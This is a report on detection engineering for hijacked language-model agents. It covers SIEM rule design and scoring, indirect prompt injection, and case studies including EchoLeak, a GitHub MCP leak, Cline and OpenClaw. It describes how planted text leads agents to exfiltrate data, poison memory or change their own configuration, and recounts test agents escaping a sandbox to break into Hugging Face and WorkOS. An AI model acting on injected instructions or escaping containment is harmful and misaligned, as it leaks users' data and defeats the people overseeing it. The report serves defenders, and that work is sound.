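# Detection engineering for deployed language model agents: telemetry, rules and coverage

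## What is detection engineering, and why is a hijacked agent hard for it to catch?

Detection engineering is writing, testing and maintaining the rules a security team uses to find attacks in its logs. The team usually sits in a security operations centre (SOC), which monitors an organisation's computers, networks and accounts for break-ins and responds to them. Many organisations now also run agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as mail, files, browsers or a command line. An outsider can hijack an agent, making it pursue the attacker's goal, just by planting text where the agent will read it. The hijacked agent acts with its own permissions, so rules written for ordinary break-ins have little in the logs to match.

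### The life of a detection rule

Servers, laptops and mail systems produce telemetry, a running record of their activity. The SOC collects it in a security information and event management system (SIEM), where the detection rules run. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U, 2026) describes a rule as a standing query in which software compares every incoming record with a pattern and puts an alert in an analyst's queue when one matches. It cites one SOC that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Of these, 0.01% corresponded to true attacks, and another 49% were correct matches on activity that turned out to have a business reason.

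One rule in the widely used Sigma format covers certutil, a certificate utility that comes with Windows. It matches any record of certutil starting with "-encode" in its command line. Attackers can use that option to disguise data before stealing it. Administrators use it too, and the rule's notes list false alarms as a possibility.

Such a rule begins as a hypothesis about attacker behaviour, here that an intruder will encode stolen data with a tool already on the machine. The security company Rapid7 says to check the data source next, before writing any logic. Nick Mitropoulos, in *You Can't Detect What You Can't See*, gives two examples that support this order, since better logic would not have helped in either. A colleague of his spent hours looking for file hashes (digital fingerprints of files) in the logs of a web proxy, which don't contain them. A client in Germany complained that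 his team had missed certain activity, but the client had never forwarded the logs from the affected systems.

Engineers then write the rule's logic and test it. The consultancy NVISO tests a rule by replaying attack data (*Detection Engineering*, 2025). Testing on harmless data is just as important, because a rule that matches everything would pass a test made only of attacks. In *How It's Made*, Teuwen, Zambon and Allodi (2026) list the precautions that earlier work recommends: unit tests with malicious and benign samples, a run over historical benign data, and deployment in stages.

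They also studied sixty participants, mostly students, who wrote 3,146 valid rules for Suricata, a system that inspects network traffic. The participants could see how their rules did on a few test recordings, while hidden tests measured the rules against newer or more complex traffic. One scenario involved web servers that leak their configuration through phpinfo, a built-in PHP function. A weak rule matches requests for an address containing "/phpinfo.", so it fires on failed attempts and misses pages with any other name. A good rule matches the leaked page's title in the server's reply, so it works however the attacker phrased the request. Only about half the participants improved a rule further after it had passed the tests they could see.

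Once the rule is running on real traffic, someone has to tune it. If a backup program keeps setting off a rule, an analyst adds an exclusion for that program. Each exclusion makes sense when it is added. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U followed nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules, and counted 1,642 additions of exclusions and 304 removals. They estimate that 86.7% of exclusions are still in force after three years. Of the exclusions that depend on a file path, an attacker with no special privileges could satisfy 64.1% by choosing the right filename. The last stage is retirement. Splunk's *Detection Engineering Explained* lists measuring rules and dropping ineffective ones among the routine tasks, but Mitropoulos finds that most teams put off this kind of review.

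### What a rule should match, and how to score it

David Bianco's *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013) ranks the traces an attacker leaves by how hard they are for the attacker to change. File hashes are at the base, since flipping one unused bit in a file produces a new hash. IP addresses are nearly as easy to change. Domain names take a little longer because somebody has to register and host them. The next levels are the distinctive marks that an attacker's software leaves on a network or machine, and then the software itself. The attacker's behaviour, such as reusing stolen credentials in a particular way, is at the top because changing it means learning new methods. Teams prefer rules near the top because the attacker can't escape them by editing a string. However, *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), which examined alerts and incident reports from two of the largest customers of one SOC, found that rules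 on fixed indicators contributed most to detecting incidents, so it makes sense to keep both kinds.

Scoring a rule requires four counts. In the invented example below, a team runs a rule over 1,000 past cases, 20 of which were attacks.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Harmless cases | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 64 | 936 | 1,000 |

*Recall* is the share of attacks that the rule flags, here 15 of 20, or 75%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. *Precision* is the share of alerts that are true, here 15 of 64, or about 23%. The false-positive rate is easy to confuse with the share of alerts that are false, which is 77% here because harmless cases far outnumber attacks.

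In the Suricata experiment, Teuwen and colleagues measured an average precision of 0.84 and an average recall of 0.59. Three professionals from a working SOC did only slightly better, with a recall of 0.65. So the typical rule was usually right when it fired but missed about two in five attacks, even though its author had a recording of the attack to work from.

### How an agent works, and how text redirects it

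An agent is built around a language model, which takes in text and produces text. A program called the client gives the model a list of tools with a description of each. When the model's output names a tool and gives arguments for it, the client makes that tool call and appends the tool's output to the model's input. The model then produces its next step, and this loop repeats until the model gives a final answer. A session is everything the agent does for one task or conversation.

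Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). Under the July 2026 specification (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026), a call carries the tool's name and arguments, and a result carries content such as text or images. The specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them by itself based on the context and the user's prompts. It also recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, but it doesn't prescribe how an application should arrange that.

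Permissions and memory also matter for security. A tool runs with the credentials of the user or of the service behind the tool, and the system that receives the call checks those credentials but has no information about why the agent made the call. Some agents also keep notes from one session to the next. If an attacker gets text into those notes, it can affect the agent days later, in a session that contains no suspicious message. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams had broken agents within ten days, and that poisoned memory was one of the methods used.

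*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), explains that agents generally combine the developer's trusted instructions with task data in a single input. This makes hijacking possible, because an attacker can write instructions into an email, a file or a web page and wait for an agent to read them. The attack is called indirect prompt injection, and it requires no direct access to the agent and no account on the system.

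Older software had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. A database engine handles commands and data differently, so programmers can prevent the attack by building queries that keep the two apart. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models offer no such fix. A model predicts the next token (a short piece of text) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after the term "confused deputy" for a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. Blocking known phrases doesn't help much either, because an attacker can keep rewording an instruction.

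When CAISI tested an agent built on a Claude 3.5 Sonnet model from October 2024, the strongest existing hijacking attack succeeded 11% of the time, and a new attack written for that model succeeded 81% of the time. Across five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% on a single attempt to 80% after 25 attempts. Models have since become far more resistant. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and that the success rate was 2.0% after 15 attempts in a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan.

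Two per cent is a good result for a model, but it still leaves security teams with a problem, because an attacker can easily email thousands of mailboxes. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the security company Barracuda has already found phishing emails with hidden instructions for AI assistants. David C advises treating prompt injection as a risk that remains after every defence, and logging enough to notice it, potentially including the model's full input and output and its tool use.

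### An example: the mail assistant

In an invented example, an employee of an engineering firm asks a mail assistant to summarise the morning's unread messages. The assistant has tools for reading, searching and sending mail, and it works under the employee's account.

1. The assistant opens a message from an outside sender. To the employee it would look like a routine enquiry from a supplier, but it also contains text meant for any AI assistant that processes it. The log gains one call to the mail-reading tool, which is exactly what the employee asked for.
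2. The assistant searches the mailbox and finds a confidential price list. The log gains a search call. Assistants search mailboxes all day, and a good summary may well need an earlier thread.
3. The assistant sends the price list to an address to which nobody at the firm has written before. The log gains a call to the sending tool. Employees write to new customers, job applicants and lawyers every week, often with attachments.
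4. The assistant gives the employee a tidy summary of the morning's mail and leaves out the price list.

That last step is realistic. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public competition in which an attack generally counted only if the agent's final reply gave no sign of it. Some attacks succeeded against each of the 13 models tested. Users tend to look only at the final reply. Most interfaces offer a history of tool calls, but the researchers judged it too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

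The SOC's existing rules do no better than the employee. A rule for suspicious sign-ins doesn't match, because there was no unauthorized sign-in. Malware signatures are useless because there is no malicious program, and the recipient's address is too new to be on a blocklist. A rule that flags attachments sent to unfamiliar addresses would fire, but it would also fire whenever a salesperson sent one to a new customer, so somebody would add an exclusion within a month.

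Looking at the steps together reveals more than looking at each one alone. A Model Context Protocol (2026) post on tool annotations discusses what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside. An agent with all three can leak data on a stranger's instructions. The post uses the example of a tool that searches email, much like the one in step 2, whose risk depends on which other tools the agent has. The risk therefore has to be assessed across the whole session. A basic Sigma rule can't do this, because the SIEM evaluates it on one record at a time and carries nothing over to the next. Sigma added rules that correlate several records only in August 2024.

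Even the full sequence doesn't show whether a theft took place. Suppose the employee had read the supplier's message and then told the assistant to find the price list and send it to that new address. The log would contain the same read, search and send, under the same account. The difference is that no user asked for the file to be sent in the theft, and a log of tool calls alone doesn't record what the user asked. Detection engineers already know the general problem. *Ambiguous Techniques* (Feffer, Cunningham and Sundar, 2025) defines ambiguous techniques as those whose observable traces don't reveal intent.

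This also makes the Pyramid of Pain less reassuring. The pyramid puts behaviour at the top because an intruder has to do things that legitimate users seldom do, and those habits are hard to change. When an attacker hijacks a mail assistant, the behaviour in the log is the assistant's own. The attacker contributes a paragraph of text, which can be different in every message.

### Hijacking, attackers' own agents and plain mistakes

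Hijacking is easy to confuse with other trouble involving agents, such as an attacker running an agent of their own. Ahmed (2026), in *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts*, reports a case in which an intruder had AI do much of the skilled work. Such an agent does what its user wants, so the SOC at a breached company faces an outside intruder, perhaps an unusually fast one, and rules for ordinary break-ins still apply. The SOC also can't see the agent's own records, because the attacker holds them, whereas a firm whose own assistant is hijacked can log every call the assistant makes.

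An agent can also go wrong without an attacker. If a user tells the mail assistant to send the price list to Anna, it might pick the wrong Anna from the address book. The search and the send would look much as they do in the hijacking, and one rule might well catch both. The investigation would be very different, because only a hijacking involves a planted message that the SOC has to find, trace to its sender and check for in other mailboxes.

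## What traces have documented agent hijackings left?

Hijackings that only stole data have left little besides ordinary records of actions such as reading an email or opening a private file. Those that took over a machine left clearer traces, including new processes, altered settings and credentials read from files. This evidence comes from a few public accounts from 2025 and early 2026, most of which describe researchers demonstrating a weakness. In one case, the compromise of the coding tool Cline, an attacker reached real users, but the evidence that the attack began with a hijacked agent is circumstantial.

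### Data theft that resembles normal use

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a real counterpart to the invented mail assistant. Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching the company's mail and documents and adding what it finds to the model's input. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that researchers at Aim Labs found a way to extract data from that input with a single email. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* reports that the attack also got past a Microsoft classifier for injected instructions and a safeguard that removes links.

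EchoLeak sent private data out inside a web address. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, explains that attacks of this family make the assistant look up private data and write it into a link to the attacker's server, which logs the addresses that visitors request. In the form Willison describes, the user has to click the link, but EchoLeak worked without a click.

An attack like this would leave three records: the email's arrival, Copilot's search of internal documents, and a web request to an odd address. The first two are normal for any Copilot user. The web request is the best place for a detection rule, but only if the log keeps the full address, which contains the stolen data. To trace the theft back to the email, an investigator would also need a list of the items Copilot retrieved for its answer.

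Aim Labs told Microsoft about the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw in January 2025, Microsoft finished the patch in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports a critical severity score of 9.3 and cites Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild. Customers can't easily check that statement because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers.

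Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a demonstration from May 2025 in which an agent leaked private data without sending it outside GitHub, a site where developers keep code in public or private repositories. The attack works on agents that use GitHub's official MCP server. The researchers set up a public repository containing a Pac-Man game and planted an issue there, which is a bug report or request that anyone with an account can file. They then asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue, fetched data from the user's private repositories and put it into a pull request, a proposed code change that anyone can read if the repository is public. The leaked data included the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

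Nobody had tampered with the tools. The demonstration used Claude Desktop, which asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. The researchers found the weakness with their own automated scanner, so there was no victim and no response time to measure.

The agent's full trace is public. A trace like that would expose the theft if it included the arguments of each tool call. A log of tool names alone would show only some reads followed by a pull request, which is routine for coding agents.

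Invariant Labs proposes a rule that checks those arguments and raises a violation when two calls in one session name different repositories. In the demonstration, it would have fired when the agent first opened a private repository, before anything leaked. It would also fire when a developer asks an agent to copy a fix from one project to another. GitHub (2025) later added a scan for secrets, such as access keys, in tool calls that involve public repositories. GitHub says the scan won't stop leaks of other data, and a salary has no fixed format for a scanner to recognise.

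### Cline, where outsiders noticed first

On 21 December 2025 the maintainers of Cline, an open-source coding tool that had reached five million installs, added an agent to sort new issues in their GitHub repository. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent by opening an issue, and the agent could run shell commands. The researcher Adnan Khan found that an issue's title could redirect the agent (adnanthekhan, 2026, *Clinejection*). The agent's job also shared a cache of reusable files with the nightly job that published test versions of Cline, so someone who controlled the agent could reach the publishing credentials even though the agent never held them.

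Khan reported the problem to Cline on 1 January and tried three more times to reach the company. He published on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent that day.

Someone else had probably gained access by then. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, a reconstruction that draws on a public archive of GitHub events, lists an account called "glthub-actions", easy to misread as GitHub's own automation account. By 31 January it had opened and closed some test issues. Between that day and 3 February, several of Cline's nightly publishing runs failed oddly, with a routine clean-up step ending without any output.

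Khan noticed because he routinely checked the public logs of those runs. He recognised the failure because a demonstration tool he had released can cause it when it malfunctions. He says legitimate failures of that step are extremely rare. A rule matching a silent failure there would probably have been precise, and it would have given Cline two weeks' warning before the attacker published anything. But it would have been near the bottom of the Pyramid of Pain, because a working copy of the tool wouldn't have caused the failure.

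The public logs don't establish how the intruder got in. Khan calls the issue-sorting agent the most obvious path but says the entry point is unclear, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* uses the phrase "reportedly exploited". The best evidence would be the agent's tool calls from late January. When Khan tried the attack on a copy of the repository, the log included the shell command the agent used to install an outside package, but he had turned on debug logging to get it.

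Even the log of tool calls would end at the install command. A package can carry a script that runs during installation, which the model has no opportunity to inspect. To find out what the script did, an investigator would need a record of the processes on the build machine.

On 10 February an anonymous correspondent told Khan that they held working Cline credentials. Khan forwarded the message to Cline, which replied the next day that it had replaced all its publishing credentials. It had also checked every release since 21 December and found no unauthorised ones, but this check couldn't have revealed a stolen token that nobody had used yet. The maintainers had deleted the wrong token two days earlier.

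At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the surviving token to publish a new version of Cline's command-line program on npm, a public registry of software packages. According to OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7*, the only change was a script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate but unrelated agent, on the user's computer.

StepSecurity, a security company that monitors npm, detected the release 14 minutes after publication, according to times in the AI Incident Database. Cline withdrew it after about eight hours. The Hacker News (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads and cites Microsoft's threat intelligence team, which saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. StepSecurity needed no information about the hijacked agent, because an unexpected install script in a popular package is suspicious however it got there. But its alert came 17 days after the first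 strange failures in Cline's logs.

### OpenClaw, where the agent has the whole computer

An OpenClaw agent can act on a user's computer without continuous supervision and may have access to files, credentials and the network. MITRE (2026), a research organisation that maintains the ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, examined four OpenClaw incidents dated between 25 January and 3 February 2026. Researchers carried out all four, and MITRE names no victim.

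The clearest of these hijackings was a demonstration by the security company HiddenLayer. The agent, OpenClaw, read a web page with hidden instructions and silently called a tool that runs commands without restriction. The resulting script added the attacker's instructions to future system prompts, the text a model receives at the start of a session. From then on, the attacker could send the agent new commands from a remote server.

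This attack leaves much more evidence than EchoLeak does. A SOC with records from the user's computer could look for a process that starts just after the agent fetches a page, an unexplained change to the agent's standing instructions, or repeated connections to an unfamiliar server. The changed instructions also remain after the session ends, so comparing them with a known good copy could reveal the attack days later.

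In another demonstration, researchers hid a malicious prompt in a "skill", a downloadable add-on for OpenClaw, and shared the skill on a public registry called ClawdHub. They also exploited flaws in the registry's programming interface to make the skill look trustworthy, and it reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour. Running the skill allowed arbitrary code to execute on the user's system. In this kind of attack, the outside content appears in the logs as an add-on installation, possibly long before anything bad happens.

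The other two incidents didn't depend on hidden text, so scanning what the agent read for injected instructions would have found nothing. On 25 January, a researcher reported hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces open to the public internet. The researcher could read credentials for connected applications from the agent's configuration file, and could get full control of the agent's container by typing requests into its chat window. In the 1 February incident, clicking a malicious link opened a page that sent requests through the user's browser to OpenClaw's local control service. The attack took milliseconds and changed the agent's configuration, after which an attacker could turn off the confirmation prompts and run shell commands on the computer itself. Defenders would have seen the researcher's access in a log of connections to the control interface, and the malicious page's attack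 in a log of configuration changes.

MITRE also describes a weakness in OpenClaw's memory, which stores web pages, user commands and the output of skills in the same way, with no trust levels and no expiry date. An analyst who finds a hostile instruction there can't tell from the memory alone whether it came from the user or a web page. The analyst would need the session traces to find out, and those may not have been kept.

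### An intrusion without a hijacker

Many of the same signals appeared in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report, OpenAI says it was testing two models on ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they got out through Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. They attacked Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold solutions to their tasks.

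No outsider had planted instructions for the agents, but they left one another notes in Artifactory that OpenAI hadn't meant them to read. OpenAI counts these notes among the causes of the misbehavior because they drew other agents away from their goal. So an agent that reads unexpected text and then misbehaves hasn't necessarily been hijacked.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the intrusion from the victim's side. A malicious dataset ran code on a machine that processes uploads. The intruder then collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. By OpenAI's account, the agents went from one such machine to administrative access across multiple clusters in less than 13 hours.

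Hugging Face, which uses a language model to sort through its security telemetry, discovered the break-in by correlating several signals. Correlation mattered because each early probe fell below the threshold for escalation, as the training organisation SANS points out.

Hugging Face then had to reconstruct events from more than 17,000 log entries. According to SANS, these were full of the agents' monologues and benchmark code that looked like rootkits, malware that hides an intruder's presence. Hugging Face's own analysis agents finished in hours work that would usually take days. They established that an autonomous agent was responsible, but when the company published its disclosure on 16 July, it still didn't know which model had been used or whose it was.

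The security vendor Elastic has since matched each stage of the intrusion to kinds of behaviour that its existing rules cover. That is plausible for stolen credentials and unexpected processes, which human intruders produce too. But Elastic sells the product and made the match afterwards, and a rule that covers a behaviour may still not produce an alert that an analyst would pick out of a full queue. The command channel would have been especially hard to catch with a rule that flags new destinations, because the traffic went to a site that the organisation already used, as in the GitHub demonstration. The script on the compromised machines fetched its commands every five seconds from a public dataset on Hugging Face itself.

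OpenAI had far better information because it held the agents' own records, but it still took weeks to understand them. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many network ports to see which respond. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. Late on 4 July the agents' heavy use made Artifactory unavailable, and an investigation the next day found an unauthorised administrator account and changed settings. OpenAI rebuilt the system and resumed the tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the following day.

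On 19 July, an alert about unusual identity-related calls to OpenAI's systems led to the full investigation. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face two days earlier, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation, and the companies realised they were probably looking at the same incident.

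The first alert was correct, and so was the responders' explanation for it. A test of hacking ability would be expected to produce a port sweep, much as a mail assistant would be expected to search a mailbox. The responders knew which task had produced the activity, but they didn't establish whether the task allowed all of it. The same question arises with a hijacked agent.

A smaller case followed in the autumn. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) reports that the software company WorkOS found an intruder in an internal sales tool. A researcher later told the company that an agent built for security testing had escaped from a sandbox. The first confirmed access was on 25 October. WorkOS noticed on 30 October, when the agent retrieved records in bulk and the number of queries jumped. A volume rule caught the bulk retrieval that day, but the quieter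 access over the previous five days raised no alarm.

### Which signals recur

In the table below, a child process is a program that another program started as a result of the agent's actions. "Not reported" means that the published accounts describe no such event, though the logs might have recorded one.

| Case | Untrusted content read | New destination | Credential access | Changed agent configuration | Child process |
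|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (demonstration) | Email | Attacker's server | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| GitHub MCP server (demonstration) | Public issue | None, the data stayed on GitHub | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Cline (real attack) | Probably an issue title | Not reported | Publishing tokens | Not reported | Install script on users' computers, probably also on the build machine |
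| OpenClaw, open control interfaces (researcher's finding) | None, the researcher typed the requests | Not reported | Configuration file | Not reported | Commands in the container |
| OpenClaw, poisoned skill (demonstration) | Downloaded skill | Not reported | Possible | Not reported | Code run through the skill |
| OpenClaw, malicious link (demonstration) | Web page, through the user's browser | Not reported | Not reported | Settings changed, confirmation could be turned off | Shell commands |
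| OpenClaw, HiddenLayer's web page (demonstration) | Web page | Remote command server | Not reported | Instructions added to later prompts | Script |
| Hugging Face intrusion (no hijacker) | Notes from other agents | Sites on the public internet | Many credentials, at both companies | Not reported, though agents altered the package store | Commands on processing machines |

A team that watched only for child processes and credential access would catch most of the Cline and OpenClaw cases but miss both EchoLeak and the GitHub demonstration. Untrusted content is present in nearly every row, but it is also present in a mail assistant's normal use, so it isn't enough to justify an alert by itself. Changes to an agent's configuration appear in only two rows, but they should also be rare in normal use, which makes them a good candidate for a rule wherever agents can alter their own settings. For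 the two pure data thefts, the only useful signals are the order and arguments of the calls.

The published cases don't show how often agents are hijacked, because they don't report how many sessions anyone examined. They also reflect what researchers chose to study. The four OpenClaw incidents in ten days may reflect interest in OpenClaw more than the behavior of its attackers, and the four July demonstrations that Constantin reported have the same problem. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, writes that the MITRE team identified "chokepoint techniques" on which attackers rely. Because that finding rests on four cases, all from researchers, it is a reasonable guess about where to start writing rules but poor evidence of what criminals do most.

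Cline is in the table partly because its build logs were public, an outsider happened to be reading them, and the attacker then published a package that thousands of people downloaded. A theft through a company's mail assistant would have none of those features, and the company might never notice it or might choose not to publish it. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are developing injection tools aimed at agents, and Barracuda's phishing emails with hidden instructions also suggest criminal interest. These tools and emails are evidence of attempts, but they don't show how many agents obeyed. Estimating that would require the companies that run agents to publish how many sessions they reviewed and how many hijackings they confirmed.

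## What do the MITRE and OWASP threat frameworks give a detection engineer?

Of the three main public frameworks, MITRE's ATT&CK gives a detection engineer the most, because it links attack techniques to the logs that reveal them. But it has no log category specific to agents. MITRE's ATLAS describes attacks on agents in detail but includes no detection logic. OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications is a list of risks, written for people who build and run agents. Engineers who want to catch the hijacked mail assistant can take names and ideas from all three, but have to write most of the detection rule themselves.

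### How ATT&CK gets from a technique to a log

ATT&CK is a free catalogue of attackers' methods. It groups techniques by tactic, the attacker's aim at each stage, such as getting into a network or taking data out. Many teams tag their rules with technique numbers so they can compare rules from different sources.

Technique entries used to include notes on detection. In October 2025, version 18 replaced the notes with a chain of linked entries, as MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2025) explains. A rule for certutil, the Windows utility that attackers can use to disguise stolen data, would fit into the chain like this:

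1. The *technique* is what the attacker does. Encoding a file to hide its contents belongs to Obfuscated Files or Information.
2. The *detection strategy* is a high-level approach to catching that technique, by the definition in SecurityWeek's *MITRE Unveils ATT&CK v18 With Updates to Detections, Mobile, ICS* (2025). The one here has the title "Behavioral Detection of Obfuscated Files or Information".
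3. An *analytic* turns the strategy into logic for one platform. A Windows analytic might look for a built-in utility that starts with an encoding option and then writes a new file.
4. The *log source* is where the records come from. Sysmon, a free Microsoft monitoring tool, writes event number 1 whenever a program starts.
5. The *data component* is the general kind of information in those records, here Process Creation. Other products record the same thing under other event numbers, so the component helps an engineer work out whether an existing log will do.

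An analytic gives the engineer a record to query and a pattern to look for. To turn it into a finished rule, the engineer still has to translate it into the SIEM's query language and choose settings such as the time window and the list of approved programs.

Version 20 followed in October 2026. For enterprise systems, MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026) lists 703 detection strategies, 1,770 analytics and 106 data components. The release has 706 techniques and sub-techniques (narrower versions of a technique), so nearly all of them probably have a detection strategy by now.

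The same release added what MITRE calls "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" and an entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. This kind of breach is the easier case for a SOC, because an attacker who uses AI against an ordinary network still leaves the usual records there.

The new techniques came without any new kind of telemetry. In October 2025 the 106 data components included Active DNS and Windows Registry Key Modification, but none was specific to a model's input, output or tool calls. In October 2026 the total was still 106, and that month's changelog lists revised components but no new ones. An analytic for a hijacked assistant would therefore have to use a broad component such as Application Log Content, which could cover almost anything a program logs. The engineer would still have to find out which of the assistant's log fields holds the recipient of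 an email.

### What ATLAS adds for agents

ATLAS applies the same scheme of tactics and techniques to attacks on AI systems. MITRE ATLAS (2021) launched in June 2021 with 30 techniques and 16 tactics, 14 of which came from ATT&CK. By September 2025 it had 66 techniques. The July 2026 data in MITRE ATLAS (2026) contain 16 tactics, 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques.

Much of the recent growth in MITRE ATLAS concerns agents. Its *Updates* (2025) lists 15 new techniques and sub-techniques for September 2025, most of them about agents, and credits the agent-related work to a collaboration with Zenity, an agent security company. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a MITRE project with companies such as Microsoft and JPMorganChase helped produce more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies.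 The project also moved ATLAS to monthly releases, so a claim that ATLAS lacks some attack can go out of date quickly.

Three of the entries from September 2025 cover most of what happened in the documented hijackings.

*AI Agent Context Poisoning* means planting content in the text an agent's model receives to cause a lasting change in the agent's behavior. The attacker may get an instruction saved to the agent's memory or leave it in a conversation thread. In ATLAS's example of a shared Slack channel, one person's message can affect how the agent later deals with everyone else. A rule applied to each user's activity separately would not connect that message to its effect on other users.

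*Modify AI Agent Configuration* covers changes to an agent's system prompt, knowledge sources, tool settings and security controls, including any requirement for human approval. Such changes outlast a single agent and affect every agent that shares the configuration. This is the most useful of the three entries for an engineer because it is effectively a list of things to monitor. If the settings are in files on a computer, ATT&CK's File Modification component already describes the telemetry, and many SOCs collect it. A rule using this telemetry could catch attacks like HiddenLayer's on OpenClaw, which added instructions to later system prompts.

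The theft of the price list is an example of *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation*. The attacker gets the agent to put sensitive data into the arguments of a tool call, and the tool delivers the data to an inbox, document or server that the attacker controls. ATLAS describes the call as "a seemingly legitimate action", such as sending an email or updating a customer record.

Some other ATLAS entries describe techniques that would defeat an obvious rule. In *Delay Execution of LLM Instructions*, the planted text tells the agent to wait for a later event, such as the user's next request. According to ATLAS, this can get around a control that blocks certain tools while untrusted text is present. It would also get around a rule that only matches when an email goes out within a minute or so of the agent reading an outside message.

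A poisoned tool can do harm even if the model follows no malicious instruction. ATLAS gives the example of an email tool that sends the message the user asked for but silently adds the attacker as a blind-copy recipient. Scanning the model's input for malicious instructions would turn up nothing, and the agent's own log might not help either, because the tool adds the address after the agent has made a normal call. An engineer could catch the extra recipient by comparing the recipients in the tool call with those in the mail server's log. ATLAS cites a real case in which a malicious MCP server for the Postmark mail service stole users' emails.

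ATLAS gives each technique a maturity label. A technique is *Feasible* if it has worked in a research or academic setting, *Demonstrated* if it has worked in a red-team exercise (an authorised mock attack) or a demonstration on a realistic system, and *Realized* if attackers have used it in a real incident. In the July data, exfiltration through tool calls is Realized, while context poisoning and changed configuration are only Demonstrated.

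The labels are a reasonable way to decide what to work on first, but they don't measure how often a technique is used, since one real incident is enough for the top label. The evidence is also biased towards attacks that somebody noticed. If an attacker poisoned an agent's memory and nobody found it, the technique would stay at Demonstrated.

### What an ATLAS entry leaves out

A technique entry in ATLAS consists of a description, references, the platforms it applies to, a maturity label and sometimes a link to a matching ATT&CK technique. It has no field for a log source or an analytic. A few descriptions contain hints about what to monitor. According to one entry, on malware that receives its commands through the website of a public AI assistant, defenders would have to watch browser automation and prompt content instead of API keys and accounts.

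The links from ATLAS to ATT&CK help with older kinds of attack. For example, an engineer who reads about OS Credential Dumping in ATLAS can follow its link to analytics in ATT&CK. In the July data, however, the techniques that an engineer would need for the mail assistant have no such link. These are the three entries described above and *Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application*, which covers hostile text that arrives by email or in a support ticket.

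D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defensive measures, doesn't fill the gap. It connects attacks to defences through artifacts, the digital objects an attack touches, such as files or processes. D3FEND's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* lists no artifacts, so there is no basis for inferring a defence. D3FEND's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* also lists none and has an invitation to contribute. Its definition is older than the one ATLAS adopted in July 2026, so MITRE may not have revisited the page for some time.

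ATLAS is more helpful with testing. Its mitigations include controlled attacks on one's own system, such as placing fake secrets in a data source and trying to extract them through the agent's tools. An engineer could run that test and check whether any existing rule fires. Running a harmless version of each attack also produces sample records, which are a good start when real incidents are scarce.

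### What kind of document is the OWASP list?

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit organisation best known for its list of the ten most serious risks in web applications. In December 2025 it published the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. The first entry, ASI01, is "Agent Goal Hijack", and others include "Tool Misuse and Exploitation" and "Memory and Context Poisoning". Each entry explains a risk, gives examples and recommends ways to prevent it.

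The OWASP list is mainly meant to help people who build or run agents decide what to protect against. It recommends logging and monitoring in general terms but doesn't include queries for particular products. A single entry can also cover a whole attack. For example, Agent Goal Hijack would apply to EchoLeak, the GitHub demonstration and HiddenLayer's attack on OpenClaw, even though the three left quite different traces.

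A detection engineer can still use the OWASP list outside the SIEM, when asking developers for better logs. The developers of a mail assistant may never have opened ATT&CK, but they are more likely to know OWASP, and only they can make the assistant record its tool calls. They will probably be more receptive if the request refers to a risk on a list they already use.

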